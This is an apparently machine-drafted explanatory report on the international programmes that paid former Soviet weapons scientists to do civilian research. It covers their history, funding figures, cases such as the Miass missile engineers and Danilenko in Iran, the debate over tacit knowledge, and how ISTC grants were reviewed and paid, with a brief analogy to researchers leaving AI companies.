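# Redirecting and retaining scientists with dangerous specialised skills: weapons programmes and AI

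## Why did governments start paying weapons scientists to do civilian research?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, thousands of its scientists and engineers knew how to design and build weapons of mass destruction (WMD, meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons) and the missiles that carry them. The successor governments could barely pay them. Western officials feared that some would sell their skills abroad, so from 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and several smaller donors paid tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to do civilian research at their own institutes. Researchers who leave the companies that train the most capable AI models now raise a related question, since some of what they know could also be used to do harm.

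Redirection means paying scientists with weapons skills to do civilian work instead. Retention means keeping scientists in their present country, or with their present employer, so that their skills do not move. One grant can do both, but scientists can also stay without being fully redirected. An engineer who quits a missile plant to open a shop in Moscow has left weapons work and stayed in the country without any donor's money. A warhead designer who spends half the week on a grant and the other half on warheads has also stayed, but his work has only partly changed.

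### Pay and orders at the institutes

The Soviet central government funded nearly all research, and applied science mainly served the military. This funding was already shrinking in 1985 and fell steeply after 1991. Much of the detail comes from the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), whose committee of American specialists visited or met staff from 13 Russian institutes. Many institutes had only 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets. Salaries went unpaid for months, and the usual estimate of a mid-level researcher's pay was $100 a month. A new contract rarely raised anyone's wages, because the institute spent the money on back pay.

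At Arzamas-16, one of the two Russian institutes that design nuclear warheads, managers estimated that state funding had fallen to about a quarter of its pre-1991 level, and outside income covered barely half of what they needed. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, salaries took up 25 percent of the budget in 1991 and 65 percent in 1995, while the share for research and equipment fell from 40–50 percent to 5–7 percent. Its director thought the whole budget had shrunk to a twentieth of its former size in real terms, though the committee could not tell what he had included in the comparison. Most of the staff who stayed therefore still received some pay but had very little money for research or equipment.

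These numbers should be treated with caution, because severe inflation made comparisons across years unreliable. The figures also came mostly from directors whose institutes already held Western grants and hoped for more, which gave them reason to stress their poverty. But the committee heard the same account in many official and private conversations, and there is little doubt about the direction of change.

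Many of the nuclear staff lived in closed cities, ten fenced towns that Soviet maps omitted and that outsiders needed a permit to enter. Arzamas-16 (now Sarov) and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk) were the two design centres, while others produced plutonium or enriched uranium, or assembled warheads. When the orders stopped, there was usually no other employer in town. But people who held state secrets and lived behind a checkpoint could not easily leave the country unnoticed.

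Western governments feared that poverty would drive weapons scientists to sell their skills. Officials and journalists usually had Iran, Iraq, North Korea and terrorist groups in mind as buyers. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, recalled the worry that designers, testers and fabricators would leave in large numbers for a growing market in nuclear skills. Both men helped to govern the main programme that followed, so this is an insiders' account, but it shows how the danger looked at the time. The worry was a forecast based on scientists' motives, and low pay is weak evidence of how many would actually sell their skills.

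### Why guarding the materials was not enough

The first American money was mostly for dealing with weapons rather than scientists. In November 1991 Congress set aside $400 million of the defence budget to help transport, store, safeguard and destroy Soviet nuclear and other weapons, an effort known as Nunn-Lugar after the two senators behind it. Guards, locks and inventories suit this task because people can count warheads, weigh plutonium and notice when a container is missing.

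Skill is harder to guard than weapons materials because scientists take it home every evening. They can teach it to a foreign team without losing any of it, so an inventory will not reveal the transfer. They do not have to emigrate, since a few consulting trips or some correspondence may be enough.

Part of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions do not fully convey. A machinist who has shaped plutonium parts knows how the metal behaves under the tool, and a microbiologist who has run a large fermenter can recognise a batch that is going wrong. A government that had stolen the drawings and manuals might still need years to learn such things, though hiring someone with experience could shorten that time. This is a reason to worry about people as well as documents. But the need for tacit knowledge also limits the danger, because weapons work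 draws on the knowledge of whole teams, so one recruit brings only a fragment of it, and skills fade without practice.

How much the scientists matter depends on the weapon. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to make, so a buyer who has excellent physicists but neither material cannot build one. The micro-organisms used in biological weapons multiply, and much of the equipment for growing them is also used in medicine and industry. Locking up stocks therefore gives less protection against biological weapons, and making them depends more on what people know how to do.

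### The programmes

Weapons scientists started the cooperation themselves, when researchers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, began joint work in basic science with Russian colleagues at Arzamas-16 almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved. Some American and Russian weapons scientists already knew one another from a joint experiment in 1988 on verifying limits on nuclear tests. These lab-to-lab contacts showed the US government the conditions inside the institutes but, as Alessi and Lehman noted, could not provide major funding.

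The larger sums came through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), an intergovernmental body in Moscow that pays former weapons scientists for civilian projects. Germany first proposed an international scheme like this in 1991. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed the founding agreement on 27 November 1992, but the Russian parliament delayed it. Opponents there argued that diplomatic immunity would let the centre's staff spy, that audit rights would open secret sites to foreigners, and that the provisions on intellectual property and currency were weak. The National Research Council found that a broader unease lay behind these complaints, about foreign governments steering Russian science and meddling in Russian security. Alain Gerard, who later ran the centre, recalled in ISTC's *Annual Report 1999* that many people at a planning meeting in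 February 1993 doubted it would ever happen. President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in September 1993, the four parties agreed in December to start provisionally, and the centre opened in March 1994.

Governments designed the ISTC to stop an exodus that they expected in 1992, but its first grants came more than two years after the Soviet collapse, so anyone determined to leave at once had time to do so. The first $49 million that the United States gave the ISTC was also only about 3 percent of the $1.5 billion that Nunn-Lugar, the source of the money, had received by 1996.

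Ukraine was reluctant to join a centre based in Moscow, so it got its own. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine signed the agreement for the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) in 1993, and it began work in Kyiv in 1995. The European Union later took Sweden's place, according to NTI, a Washington foundation that works on nuclear and biological risks. The STCU does the same work as the ISTC on a smaller scale, and together they are known as the Science Centers.

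The US Department of Energy ran two schemes that were more commercial. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which began in 1994 as the Industrial Partnering Program, paired weapons institutes with American laboratories and companies on projects that might lead to a product. The Nuclear Cities Initiative followed in 1998 and aimed to create civilian jobs in the closed cities, so that Russia could shrink its weapons complex without putting residents out of work.

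Two other bodies set out to save Soviet science in general, and weapons scientists could benefit from both. The financier George Soros paid for the International Science Foundation, which started in 1992 and soon gave out more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500, about five months' pay for a mid-level researcher. It then supported some 3,500 research teams before it stopped making grants in 1996. The US National Science Foundation set up the non-profit Civilian Research and Development Foundation in 1995, with public and private money, to fund joint projects between American and former Soviet scientists. The new foundation also helped the US government review the technical quality of ISTC proposals.

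### What the ISTC was for

The founders of the ISTC wrote a primary aim and a set of secondary ones into Article II of their agreement, and the centre's statute, which the National Research Council reprinted, repeats the wording. The primary aim is to give weapons scientists and engineers, particularly those with skills in WMD or missiles, "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities". The secondary aims are:

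- to help solve national or international technical problems;
- to reinforce the transition to market economies that respond to civilian needs;
- to support basic and applied research, in fields such as environmental protection, energy production and nuclear safety;
- to bring scientists from the region into the international scientific community.

The word "thereby" joins the two parts: the centre was to achieve the wider benefits through the weapons scientists' new work. On a strict reading, a grant for dull research by a former warhead designer would meet this aim, but a grant for excellent environmental research by people who had never worked on weapons would not. A donor who cared most about Russia's economy or its rivers might well prefer to fund the environmental research.

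Neither part of the article mentions emigration or the sale of secrets, although the centre was created to prevent both. Alessi and Lehman described the main goal as keeping scientists at home, in peaceful research and away from would-be proliferators, which adds retention to redirection. The National Research Council gave the STCU's main objective as keeping talented weapons experts in Ukraine. People could therefore reach different verdicts on the same grant, depending on whether they judged it by whether a weapons scientist got civilian work, whether he stayed in the country, or whether the research was any good.

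The order of the aims has also changed. By 1999 the ISTC listed five objectives. Redirection came first, but the list no longer included the word that had made the other objectives depend on it. The agreement in force since December 2017, which ISTC's *Strategic Roadmap* summarises, has four objectives. Improving international mechanisms against proliferation now comes first. Redirection comes second and extends to people with dual-use skills, meaning skills that have both civilian and weapons uses.

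### Letting the scientists in

The main alternative was to admit the scientists as immigrants. In October 1992 Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, which allowed up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet republics, not counting their families, to settle in the United States without the job offer that such applicants normally needed. It covered experts in nuclear, chemical, biological and other high-technology fields. The law ran for four years, and in 2002 Congress revived it and raised the limit to 950.

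Immigration was attractive because a weapons designer who had settled in California with his family was unlikely to go and work for Iran, and nobody had to renew his grant every three years. But the numbers were small. By March 1996 ISTC projects had involved more than 12,000 people, sixteen times the original ceiling on visas. Emigration to America also removed the talent that the secondary aims were meant to preserve. The National Research Council had warned the White House in 1992 that the successor states could hardly prosper if their science withered. The United States was paying some scientists to stay while offering visas to others. This was consistent if the only worry was who employed them, but it conflicted with the aim of keeping Russian science healthy.

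### How much money and how many people

The Science Centers' totals are uncertain. The latest figures for the older centre, in the undated ISTC *Fact Sheet*, are more than $1.6 billion in funding, over 4,500 projects and over 80,000 scientists. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* of 2018 gives just over $1.2 billion and 76,000 scientists up to December 2017. Growth cannot explain the gap of some $400 million, because the yearly sums in ISTC's *Annual Report 2023* add up to only about $72 million for 2015 to 2023. The undated sheet also gives about $1.5 billion for Russia alone up to 2015, which is more than the 2018 total for all countries. The centre may have changed what it counts. Until someone reconciles the figures, "more than $1.2 billion" is the safer claim.

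*Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*, in Euromaidan Press, reported over $470 million for nearly 2,400 STCU projects but gave no count of people. The two centres together have therefore handled between $1.7 billion and $2.1 billion.

Only $569.4 million of the ISTC's $1.2 billion was paid to individuals as research grants, or about $7,500 per person over more than two decades. Most projects also employed some people with no weapons background, so not everyone counted in that average was a weapons scientist.

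Both centres still exist, though they have changed. The ISTC moved from Moscow to Astana in 2015, and Russia is no longer a member. In January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 international organisations, including the STCU but not the ISTC (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The European Union still funds the STCU in Kyiv. The ISTC's programme for October and November 2026 includes a course in Almaty on measuring shear waves and a seminar in Dushanbe on EU sanctions.

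## How often has weapons expertise reached new hands through individual scientists?

The exodus of Russian weapons scientists that Western officials feared in 1992 did not happen. Schweitzer (2000), who ran the ISTC in its early years and kept visiting the institutes afterwards, reports in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets by the end of the decade. Tens of thousands had instead left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities. Russian emigration statistics quoted by the National Research Council support his account. Of some 35,000 people who left Russia in the second half of 1992, only 67 held a candidate degree, roughly a PhD, and seven held the higher doctorate.

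Emigration is a poor measure of the danger. Schweitzer thought that secrets were most likely to leak on short, officially approved trips abroad. In 1996 about 4,000 Russian researchers were working abroad on temporary contracts, and he guessed that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West. He could not check because the statistics grouped those countries under "other". The evidence on weapons skills therefore consists of a few cases that police, inspectors or journalists uncovered.

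### The missile engineers from Miass

In the largest known attempt, North Korea tried to hire engineers from the Makeyev Design Bureau, which designed the Soviet navy's submarine-launched missiles in Miass, a town in the Urals. From February 1992, Anatoliy Rubtsov, a Russian physicist posing as a government official, offered specialists there $1,500 to $4,000 a month, according to the *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments*, which CNS, a research centre on weapons proliferation, compiled from press reports. Senior scientists in Russia then earned less than $50 a month. The chronology also records that North Korean officials first approached Rubtsov at a seminar in Beijing in April 1991, before the Soviet Union collapsed, and that their embassy in Moscow paid him to recruit.

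Ten of the recruits flew to North Korea in August 1992 to check that the offer was genuine. On 15 October Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, and on 5 November they stopped a second group, bringing the total to 64. The authorities kept the October group at a rest house outside Moscow for two months and then sent them home. In January 1993 Russia threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists.

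According to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests*, nobody disputes that police detained more than 60 missile specialists bound for North Korea. Their motive is also fairly clear, since an expert from a Russian defence firm blamed low wages. Reports that nuclear physicists tried to go there too are much weaker. In one, police stopped ten physicists in October 1992; in another, they stopped 36 in August at Khabarovsk airport, which reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea.

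What North Korea gained is less clear. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the Makeyev scientists had reached North Korea and given advice. The article dates the arrests to the summer of 1993, probably by mistake, because the Russian news agency Itar-Tass reported in February 1993 that the engineers had already gone home. American analysts put more weight on a missile that North Korea tested successfully in June 2016, which appears to share its engine and many design features with an old Makeyev missile. But North Korea could have obtained engines and drawings without the engineers. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told the Los Angeles Times that the paper trail of Russian help ended in the early 1990s, though other experts believed that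 the work had continued. If Makeyev engineers did take the design to Pyongyang in the 1990s, North Korea needed some two decades to fly it successfully.

### Danilenko in Iran

Vyacheslav Danilenko is the best-known individual case, and what he did is still in dispute. He spent about thirty years at the Chelyabinsk-70 warhead design centre, where he became an expert in explosives. In 1995, while looking for work, he contacted the Iranian embassy and offered to help Iran produce nanodiamonds, tiny synthetic diamonds that can be made with explosives and are used for grinding and polishing. He told RFE/RL, a US government-funded broadcaster, that he had lectured on this subject for six years and done nothing else. Iran has confirmed that he was in the country from 1996 to 2001 and gives the same account of his work.

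In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert from another country's weapons programme had helped Iran develop explosives technology relevant to a nuclear weapon. The IAEA did not name the expert, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), a Washington research group, identified him as Danilenko from other IAEA documents. David Albright, who heads the group, told RFE/RL that the Iranian who hired Danilenko ran the centre then in charge of Iran's secret nuclear work and was very unlikely to have been interested in nanodiamonds. He added that in 2003 Iran had carried out a weapons-related experiment with an instrument that Danilenko had described in a paper more than a decade earlier.

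In *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background, Research, and Proliferation Concerns*, Gorwitz reviewed the open scientific literature and concluded that Danilenko had helped develop explosive methods and measuring systems that were vital to Soviet nuclear weapons. Sceptics doubt that he was ever a weapons scientist. Porter (2011), in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, argued that he had worked solely on nanodiamonds since the start of his career. London Review of Books' *Old News* gave nanodiamonds as his main interest for almost forty years, and it quoted an American diplomatic account of Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, as "solidly in the U.S. court". Gorwitz's argument is stronger, because he cited specific work and because Danilenko himself has not denied that his job at Chelyabinsk-70 was highly classified.

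The IAEA became more guarded about what he passed on in Iran. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) says only that Iran "could have benefitted" from the foreign expert. Inspectors still saw a match between his publications and both the 2003 experiment and test equipment that Iran had reportedly installed at a military site. However, anyone can read a publication, so the match does not prove that he helped in person. The inspectors also judged that the explosives technology had a few uses besides nuclear weapons. There is good evidence that a man with weapons skills went to work in Iran because he needed a job, but only circumstantial evidence that he knowingly worked on a weapon there.

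The ISTC's grant programme had been open for about a year when Danilenko went to the embassy, but it paid scientists for work at their institutes, and his career at Chelyabinsk-70 was already over.

### Offers, refusals and official sales

Most other reports concern offers, and nobody knows how many of them led to a transfer of expertise. In late 1998 two American journalists found Iranian business cards at several former biological weapons institutes around Moscow. Two interviewees knew of about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran. The Iranians were offering $5,000 a month, and one microbiologist said that the recruiters had bluntly proposed a return to biological weapons work. Schweitzer, who was visiting the same institutes at the time, found the account unsettling but the details vague. The account is second-hand and does not establish what the travellers did in Iran.

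Other scientists said they had turned down approaches from representatives of Middle Eastern countries. These physicists worked at a Moscow institute where even managers had gone three years without pay, and at others like it, and were ready to repair video recorders for a living. People would be likely to tell a reporter they had refused even if they had not, but Schweitzer also believed that loyalty to Russia and to their institutes held most specialists back. In 1993 he came across a leaflet in which a Hong Kong company with a history of arranging arms shipments to China claimed to have files on hundreds of former Soviet missile and nuclear experts willing to work abroad. Six years later he still did not know whether it had placed any of them.

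Some transfers had official approval. Schweitzer suspected that the Russian security services would relax their secrecy rules if Moscow thought the price was high enough, and he found that institutes considered how much each foreign partner would pay even when Washington threatened to cut off aid. In early 1999 the US government barred two Moscow technical universities from receiving its funds because of their dealings with Iran. A research grant to one scientist does little to stop a sale that his director or government has approved.

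The smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment effort, sold designs and equipment more than scientists' labour. In the 2015 assessment, the IAEA said that a "clandestine nuclear supply network", generally taken to be Khan's, may have given Iran design information for a nuclear weapon in the early 1990s. Iran showed the inspectors a one-page handwritten offer of enrichment technology, and in 2005 they found a 15-page technical document in Iran that was relevant to weapons. They found no Iranian work that they could trace directly to that document or to the network's design information. Khan ran a government laboratory, so the poverty that drove the Miass engineers does not explain his conduct, and a grant for civilian research would have offered him little.

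Danilenko, the 64 people from Miass and the half-dozen who reportedly went to Iran add up to about 70 specialists, and the police stopped most of them. If 60,000 people had skills worth buying, as Schweitzer estimated, this is roughly one in 850. The real number is probably higher, because successful secret sales leave few traces.

### Why one recruit may bring little

How much these few cases matter depends on what one person can carry to a new employer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that this is usually much less than people fear. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* locates tacit knowledge in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals build up personal knowledge through years of practice. Teams develop what she calls communal knowledge by working together, and no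 single member holds all of it. Further knowledge lies in an organisation's habits and in the way it divides up the work. A scientist who leaves takes only the personal knowledge, and a team's communal knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

Her main example is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which had orders to produce an anthrax weapon designed by a Russian institute. The plant had detailed instructions, samples and the full support of the state, but it still needed five years to succeed. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took another three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

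A foreign buyer would have a harder time than the staff at Stepnogorsk did. The buyer would have to master every stage from the laboratory to a usable weapon, and each stage needs different skills. Most secret programmes start with little relevant expertise, and secrecy stops people from sharing what they learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found the same obstacles in small programmes as in large ones. Her cases included apartheid South Africa's Project Coast and the programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

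Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has developed these ideas with Kathleen Vogel, a specialist in science and security. Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar, called Vogel her closest collaborator when introducing a discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Eden admired the book but asked whether its argument would still hold given new gene-editing tools, which had made some laboratory work much easier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly answers this question in her later article, which considers AI instead. She argues that better instructions do not replace experience, and that someone without experience in the field cannot tell when the instructions are wrong.

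### Why one specialist may be enough

Schweitzer considered what the buyers needed and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that most governments that wanted such weapons already had people who could lead a programme, many with degrees from elite American and European universities, but lacked practical experience with real weapons. They wanted narrow specialists who could fill in technical details and, above all, engineers and technicians who had turned laboratory results into working hardware. On this view, a single recruit can save a programme years because he already knows which approaches failed and can solve the one problem the local team is stuck on.

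Danilenko would be a good example if the IAEA's suspicions are right. He brought one speciality to a country that, in the IAEA's judgement, had an organisation suited to coordinating weapons-related work until the end of 2003. But neither Schweitzer nor the IAEA estimated how much time any recruit had saved, so the claim about years saved is plausible but unproven.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was explaining why outsiders struggle to reproduce a whole weapon, while Schweitzer was thinking of states that had already completed most of a weapon's development. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also says that a programme's success depends partly on foreign technical help and the state's capacity to absorb it. One specialist is therefore very useful to a government with its own trained teams but of little use to a group starting from nothing. Stepnogorsk supports both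 views, since the written instructions failed there but visiting experts supplied the missing knowledge. Those experts came as a team, however, and North Korea likewise tried to hire dozens of colleagues from a single design bureau.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence also comes mainly from biology, where living organisms react to small changes in handling and surroundings. It is less certain how far that evidence applies to explosives or rocket engines.

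### How many people held critical knowledge?

Officials and experts in Washington debated this question in 1991 and 1992 without reaching a formal agreement. Schweitzer recalled a commonly accepted total of about 500 people, which he thought was "grossly off the mark". His own figure was about 60,000.

| Estimate | Nuclear | Chemical and biological | Missiles and aerospace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
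| Washington, early 1990s | 200 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Schweitzer | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The estimates differ mostly because of who was counted. The Washington experts counted people who could lead a weapons programme. Schweitzer counted everyone with long hands-on experience of developing and testing real weapons, and distinguished them from the nearly one million people who had worked in the Soviet weapons complex in some capacity. He and Russian specialists who knew the workforce reviewed national employment statistics, then went through the key institutes one by one. The result was an informed estimate, and he did not publish the figures for each institute.

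The National Research Council estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 people formed the core of Russian research on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that another 40,000 to 50,000 had knowledge that might interest hostile states. A footnote attributes these estimates to the ISTC by way of Schweitzer, then the ISTC's executive director, so they are not independent support for the large figure. That figure rests mainly on one man, who was running a programme that needed a large number of candidates. The small figure has even less support, since the only source for it here is the recollection of someone who disagreed with it.

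The design of a sensible grant programme depends on the choice between them. If the danger lay in about 500 potential leaders, donors could have listed them by name and supported each one for years. At Schweitzer's rough price of $5,000 for a year of a Russian specialist's work, this would have cost $2.5 million a year. By March 1996 the ISTC had already paid about 12,500 people, 25 times as many, although National Research Council figures do not show whether those 500 were among them.

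If narrow specialists matter as well, the same calculation puts the cost at $300 million a year for all 60,000, and the 12,500 were at most a fifth of the people donors needed to reach. Grants would have to go to technicians and mid-level engineers as well as well-known scientists. Schweitzer estimated that about a third of the 60,000 were still doing weapons work, a third had retired or gone into business, and a third were in their laboratories looking for civilian uses for their skills. Grants paid through an institute could therefore not reach the roughly 20,000 who had retired or gone into business. Chinese organisations reportedly recruited retired weapons specialists from this group in the Urals.

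Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies that donors should support working teams rather than individual scientists. A donor who accepts it would worry less about one microbiologist leaving for Tehran than about a recruiter hiring a whole department, and would give priority to groups whose members together still cover several stages of weapons work. But a grant that keeps such a group together at home also preserves its communal knowledge, which would fade if the members left for unrelated work such as driving taxis or running shops.

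## How does a redirection grant work, from proposal to payment?

An ISTC grant supports a team at an institute, but each member receives wages separately. Projects last from six months to more than three years and employ senior weapons scientists together with junior colleagues and technicians. The scientists' own government, a committee of scientific advisers and the funding governments all review the proposal before anyone is paid.

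### From proposal to vote

ISTC's *Statute* (1994) allows any person, institution or government to submit a proposal, though weapons scientists normally apply through their institute. The proposal names the participants, describes the work and its expected results, and divides the cost into salaries, equipment, materials, travel and overhead. It must also give assurances that the centre and the funders can inspect the work and audit the spending.

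The government of the country where the work will take place, called the host government, must then consent. The centre sends it the proposal within five days and tells the governing board if it has not answered after 30 days. Silence does not count as consent, so a ministry can stop a project by ignoring the proposal. To consent, an official signs a short form, ISTC's *Host Governmental Concurrence*, which states that the government agrees to the submission of one named project. Host governments approved most proposals, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. But some institutes never submitted any, so the donors could not reach their staff through the centre.

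Meanwhile the centre sends copies to its Scientific Advisory Committee, which the funding governments and the host country appoint. Each member may consult up to three outside experts and has 30 days to judge whether the science is sound and whether the team has the right skills and can finish in the time allowed. The board then gets at least 45 days to consider the proposal. If everyone kept to the 1994 timetable, a proposal would reach a vote in about three months, or up to six if it had just missed one of the board's quarterly meetings. But they often did not keep to it. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) reports that the ISTC's own review that year found it "difficult or impossible" for the advisers to meet their deadline. By 2001 the board was meeting only two or three times a year.

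Each donor chooses which projects it will pay for. The US State Department, with the Departments of Defense and Energy, reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year. Officials looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute's links with Iranian scientists, and asked specialists at the US national laboratories whether the research was worth doing. Officials also checked each proposal for possible weapons uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.

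The State Department had too little money to fund every acceptable proposal. Before the Moscow board's meeting of March 2001, it reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31 of those, so two-thirds of the acceptable projects got no American money in that round. Under ISTC's *User Manual* (2020), an unfunded proposal becomes open for editing after the board meeting, so the team can try again.

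After the board approves a project, the centre's staff and the team agree on a work plan that lists the tasks and who will do them. Donors can ask for changes at this stage. For example, the State Department has required teams to add an American collaborator, accept closer oversight or budget for more trips to the West. The project agreement forbids the transfer of sensitive weapons information and requires the institute to return unspent money. If the institute breaks the terms, the centre can demand back everything it has paid. Donors don't have to pay, and work can't begin, until the centre's executive director has signed the agreement.

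The process is still slow. ISTC's *Call for Joint Research Proposals*, for projects between Japan and five countries in Central Asia and the Caucasus, opened in April 2026. The board is due to decide in December, and no project can start before January 2027, so the earliest applicants will have waited eight months. Host governments now give their consent after the centre draws up a shortlist.

### Paying people rather than institutes

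Once work begins, the scientists fill in timesheets and the institute sends the centre a financial and a technical report every quarter. The centre checks the financial report before paying each participant's wages into a personal bank account. In 2001 senior weapons scientists received an average of $20 to $22 a day, free of tax, while the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Both centres treated 220 days as a full working year, so a scientist who worked on a project full-time earned roughly $4,400 to $4,800 a year. The Western and Japanese governments did not allow grants to cover pension or social insurance contributions.

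If an institute had received the whole sum, it might have spent it on back pay, as institutes often did with new contracts, and left the people doing the work no better off. Taxes would have taken a further share, but the founding agreement exempted the grants. Paying named people for recorded days also helped auditors, who could compare bank transfers with timesheets and interview the people who had filled them in. The Department of Energy introduced direct, tax-free payments in its IPP programme only after a critical GAO review in 1999.

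Although the ISTC paid scientists directly rather than through their institutes, its rules allowed institutes to receive up to 10 percent of a project's direct costs, excluding equipment and travel, for overhead such as heating and electricity. The institute also remained in charge of the project, because it submitted the proposal and employed the project manager. A scientist who had fallen out with the director, or had already left, therefore could not easily get a grant alone. The ISTC's *Sustainable Science and Technology Partnership Grants for Vulnerable Emigre Scientists* scheme, which began in October 2023, addresses part of this problem. It offers one-year grants to institutes in eight former Soviet republics on condition that each team includes at least ten scientists or technicians who have emigrated from Russia and have dual-use expertise.

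Staff from the centre audited each project in person at least once, spending a day at the institute to interview scientists in private and check their timesheets against the financial reports. In 1996 each ISTC project manager was responsible for about 16 projects, and the National Research Council worried that the number was rising. American military auditors also carried out 84 audits for the State Department in 1999 and 2000, 44 of them with technical experts who could judge whether the results matched the hours claimed.

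Most of the faults the auditors found were minor. Some scientists had billed for the hours budgeted rather than the hours they worked, although they usually said they had worked longer, and the technical experts often agreed. One man in Ukraine had claimed pay for days he spent in hospital, and he returned the money. At a Russian institute, however, some scientists on two projects could not show that they had done the work, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem. These results are fairly reassuring about the time the grants paid for. But institutes had 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which gave them time to prepare, and auditors had no right to see what scientists did on their other working days.

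### The commercial variant

IPP used much of the same payment machinery but aimed to leave scientists with permanent jobs in private companies. By October 2007 it had 929 projects, including drafts and inactive ones, which GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) divided into three types:

| Project type | Number | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust 1: direct work between American and former Soviet laboratories, to engage scientists quickly | 447 | Department of Energy |
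| Thrust 2: development of a technology with an American company | 479 | Department of Energy and the company |
| Thrust 3: businesses meant to support themselves | 3 | Private money, except in one project |

By 2007 the department supported only Thrust 2. It normally approved a project only after an American company had joined, and it expected the company to match its contribution in cash or in kind, for example with staff time or equipment. The company also had to belong to an industry coalition, pay dues based on its size and help outline a business plan. Sharing the cost gave the company a reason to choose work that might sell, but it also made the scientists' income depend on the company's finances. When the American partner in a project on neutralising radioactive waste went bankrupt, finding another took two years.

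At least 65 percent of a project's money had to go to the recipient countries, either as pay for the people on the project or to their institutes for supplies, equipment and overhead. For the years after 1999, Congress had capped by law the share that American laboratories could keep for managing the work at 35 percent. When the Department of Energy extended IPP to Libya, it ignored the limit and spent about $910,000 of $934,000 at its own laboratories. The need for wages was smaller in Libya because its government had said it would keep paying its former weapons scientists.

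A Russian project on new bioactive compounds, chemicals that affect living things, shows how the 65 percent rule could affect one person's income. Its budget was $1 million. The proposal listed 27 people, but 152 eventually received pay. If $650,000 went to Russia and all of it was for wages, the 27 would have received about $24,000 each, enough for more than five years of full-time work at the Science Centers' average rate of $21 a day. Divided among 152 people, the same money would have been about $4,300 each, or pay for about 204 days' work over the whole project.

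This is only an estimate, because the project's daily rate may have differed and some of the money would have gone on equipment and overhead. But it is close to the average GAO found in the payment records of 97 IPP projects, where 6,453 people shared $25.1 million. Each received about $3,900 on average, or 185 days' pay at $21 a day. A large budget could therefore give each participant less than a year's pay, especially when an institute spread the work among many people.

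### Projects that an outside body pays for

Most Science Center grants came from a limited sum for which scientists competed. STCU (2008) distinguished these regular projects from partner projects, in which an outside body uses its own budget to pay for research it wants. According to ISTC's *How to Become a Partner*, companies, foundations, universities and government departments from member countries can become partners. The other board members have 30 days to object to a new partner, and the board also approves each project.

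The ISTC advertises these projects partly on price. Partners pay below world rates, owe no customs duties and pay researchers only for hours worked. A partner can also usually obtain all or most of the rights to any invention. Under the 1994 rules for regular projects, the institute kept these rights and gave the donor a licence to use the invention commercially in its own territory. The inventors received at least 15 percent of any royalties the institute earned.

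American government laboratories could also be partners. For their projects in Ukraine and neighbouring countries, the Department of Energy's *Model Project Agreement* (2000) required the laboratory to pay the full price into the STCU's American bank account after the agreement took effect. The STCU then paid each participant for the hours that the project manager had certified. The institute could not replace key staff without the consent of both the laboratory and the STCU. The laboratory could also reject faulty goods or ask for a lower price.

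A partner that pays for useful results has good reason to keep buying them, so its money may be a better sign of lasting civilian demand than a donor's grant. But it will choose teams for what they can produce, which may have little to do with how dangerous the scientists' skills would be in the wrong hands. Companies also contributed little in the early years, providing just under 3 percent of project funding at the two centres by March 2001 ($9.3 million of $328.5 million).

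### Late and part-time pay

Scientists had to wait for their wages even when nothing went wrong. Under the model agreement, the institute reported on each three-month period within a month of its end, and payment came only after the partner approved the report. A scientist who started work on 1 January might therefore not be paid before the end of April. The agreement allowed advances for equipment but not for wages.

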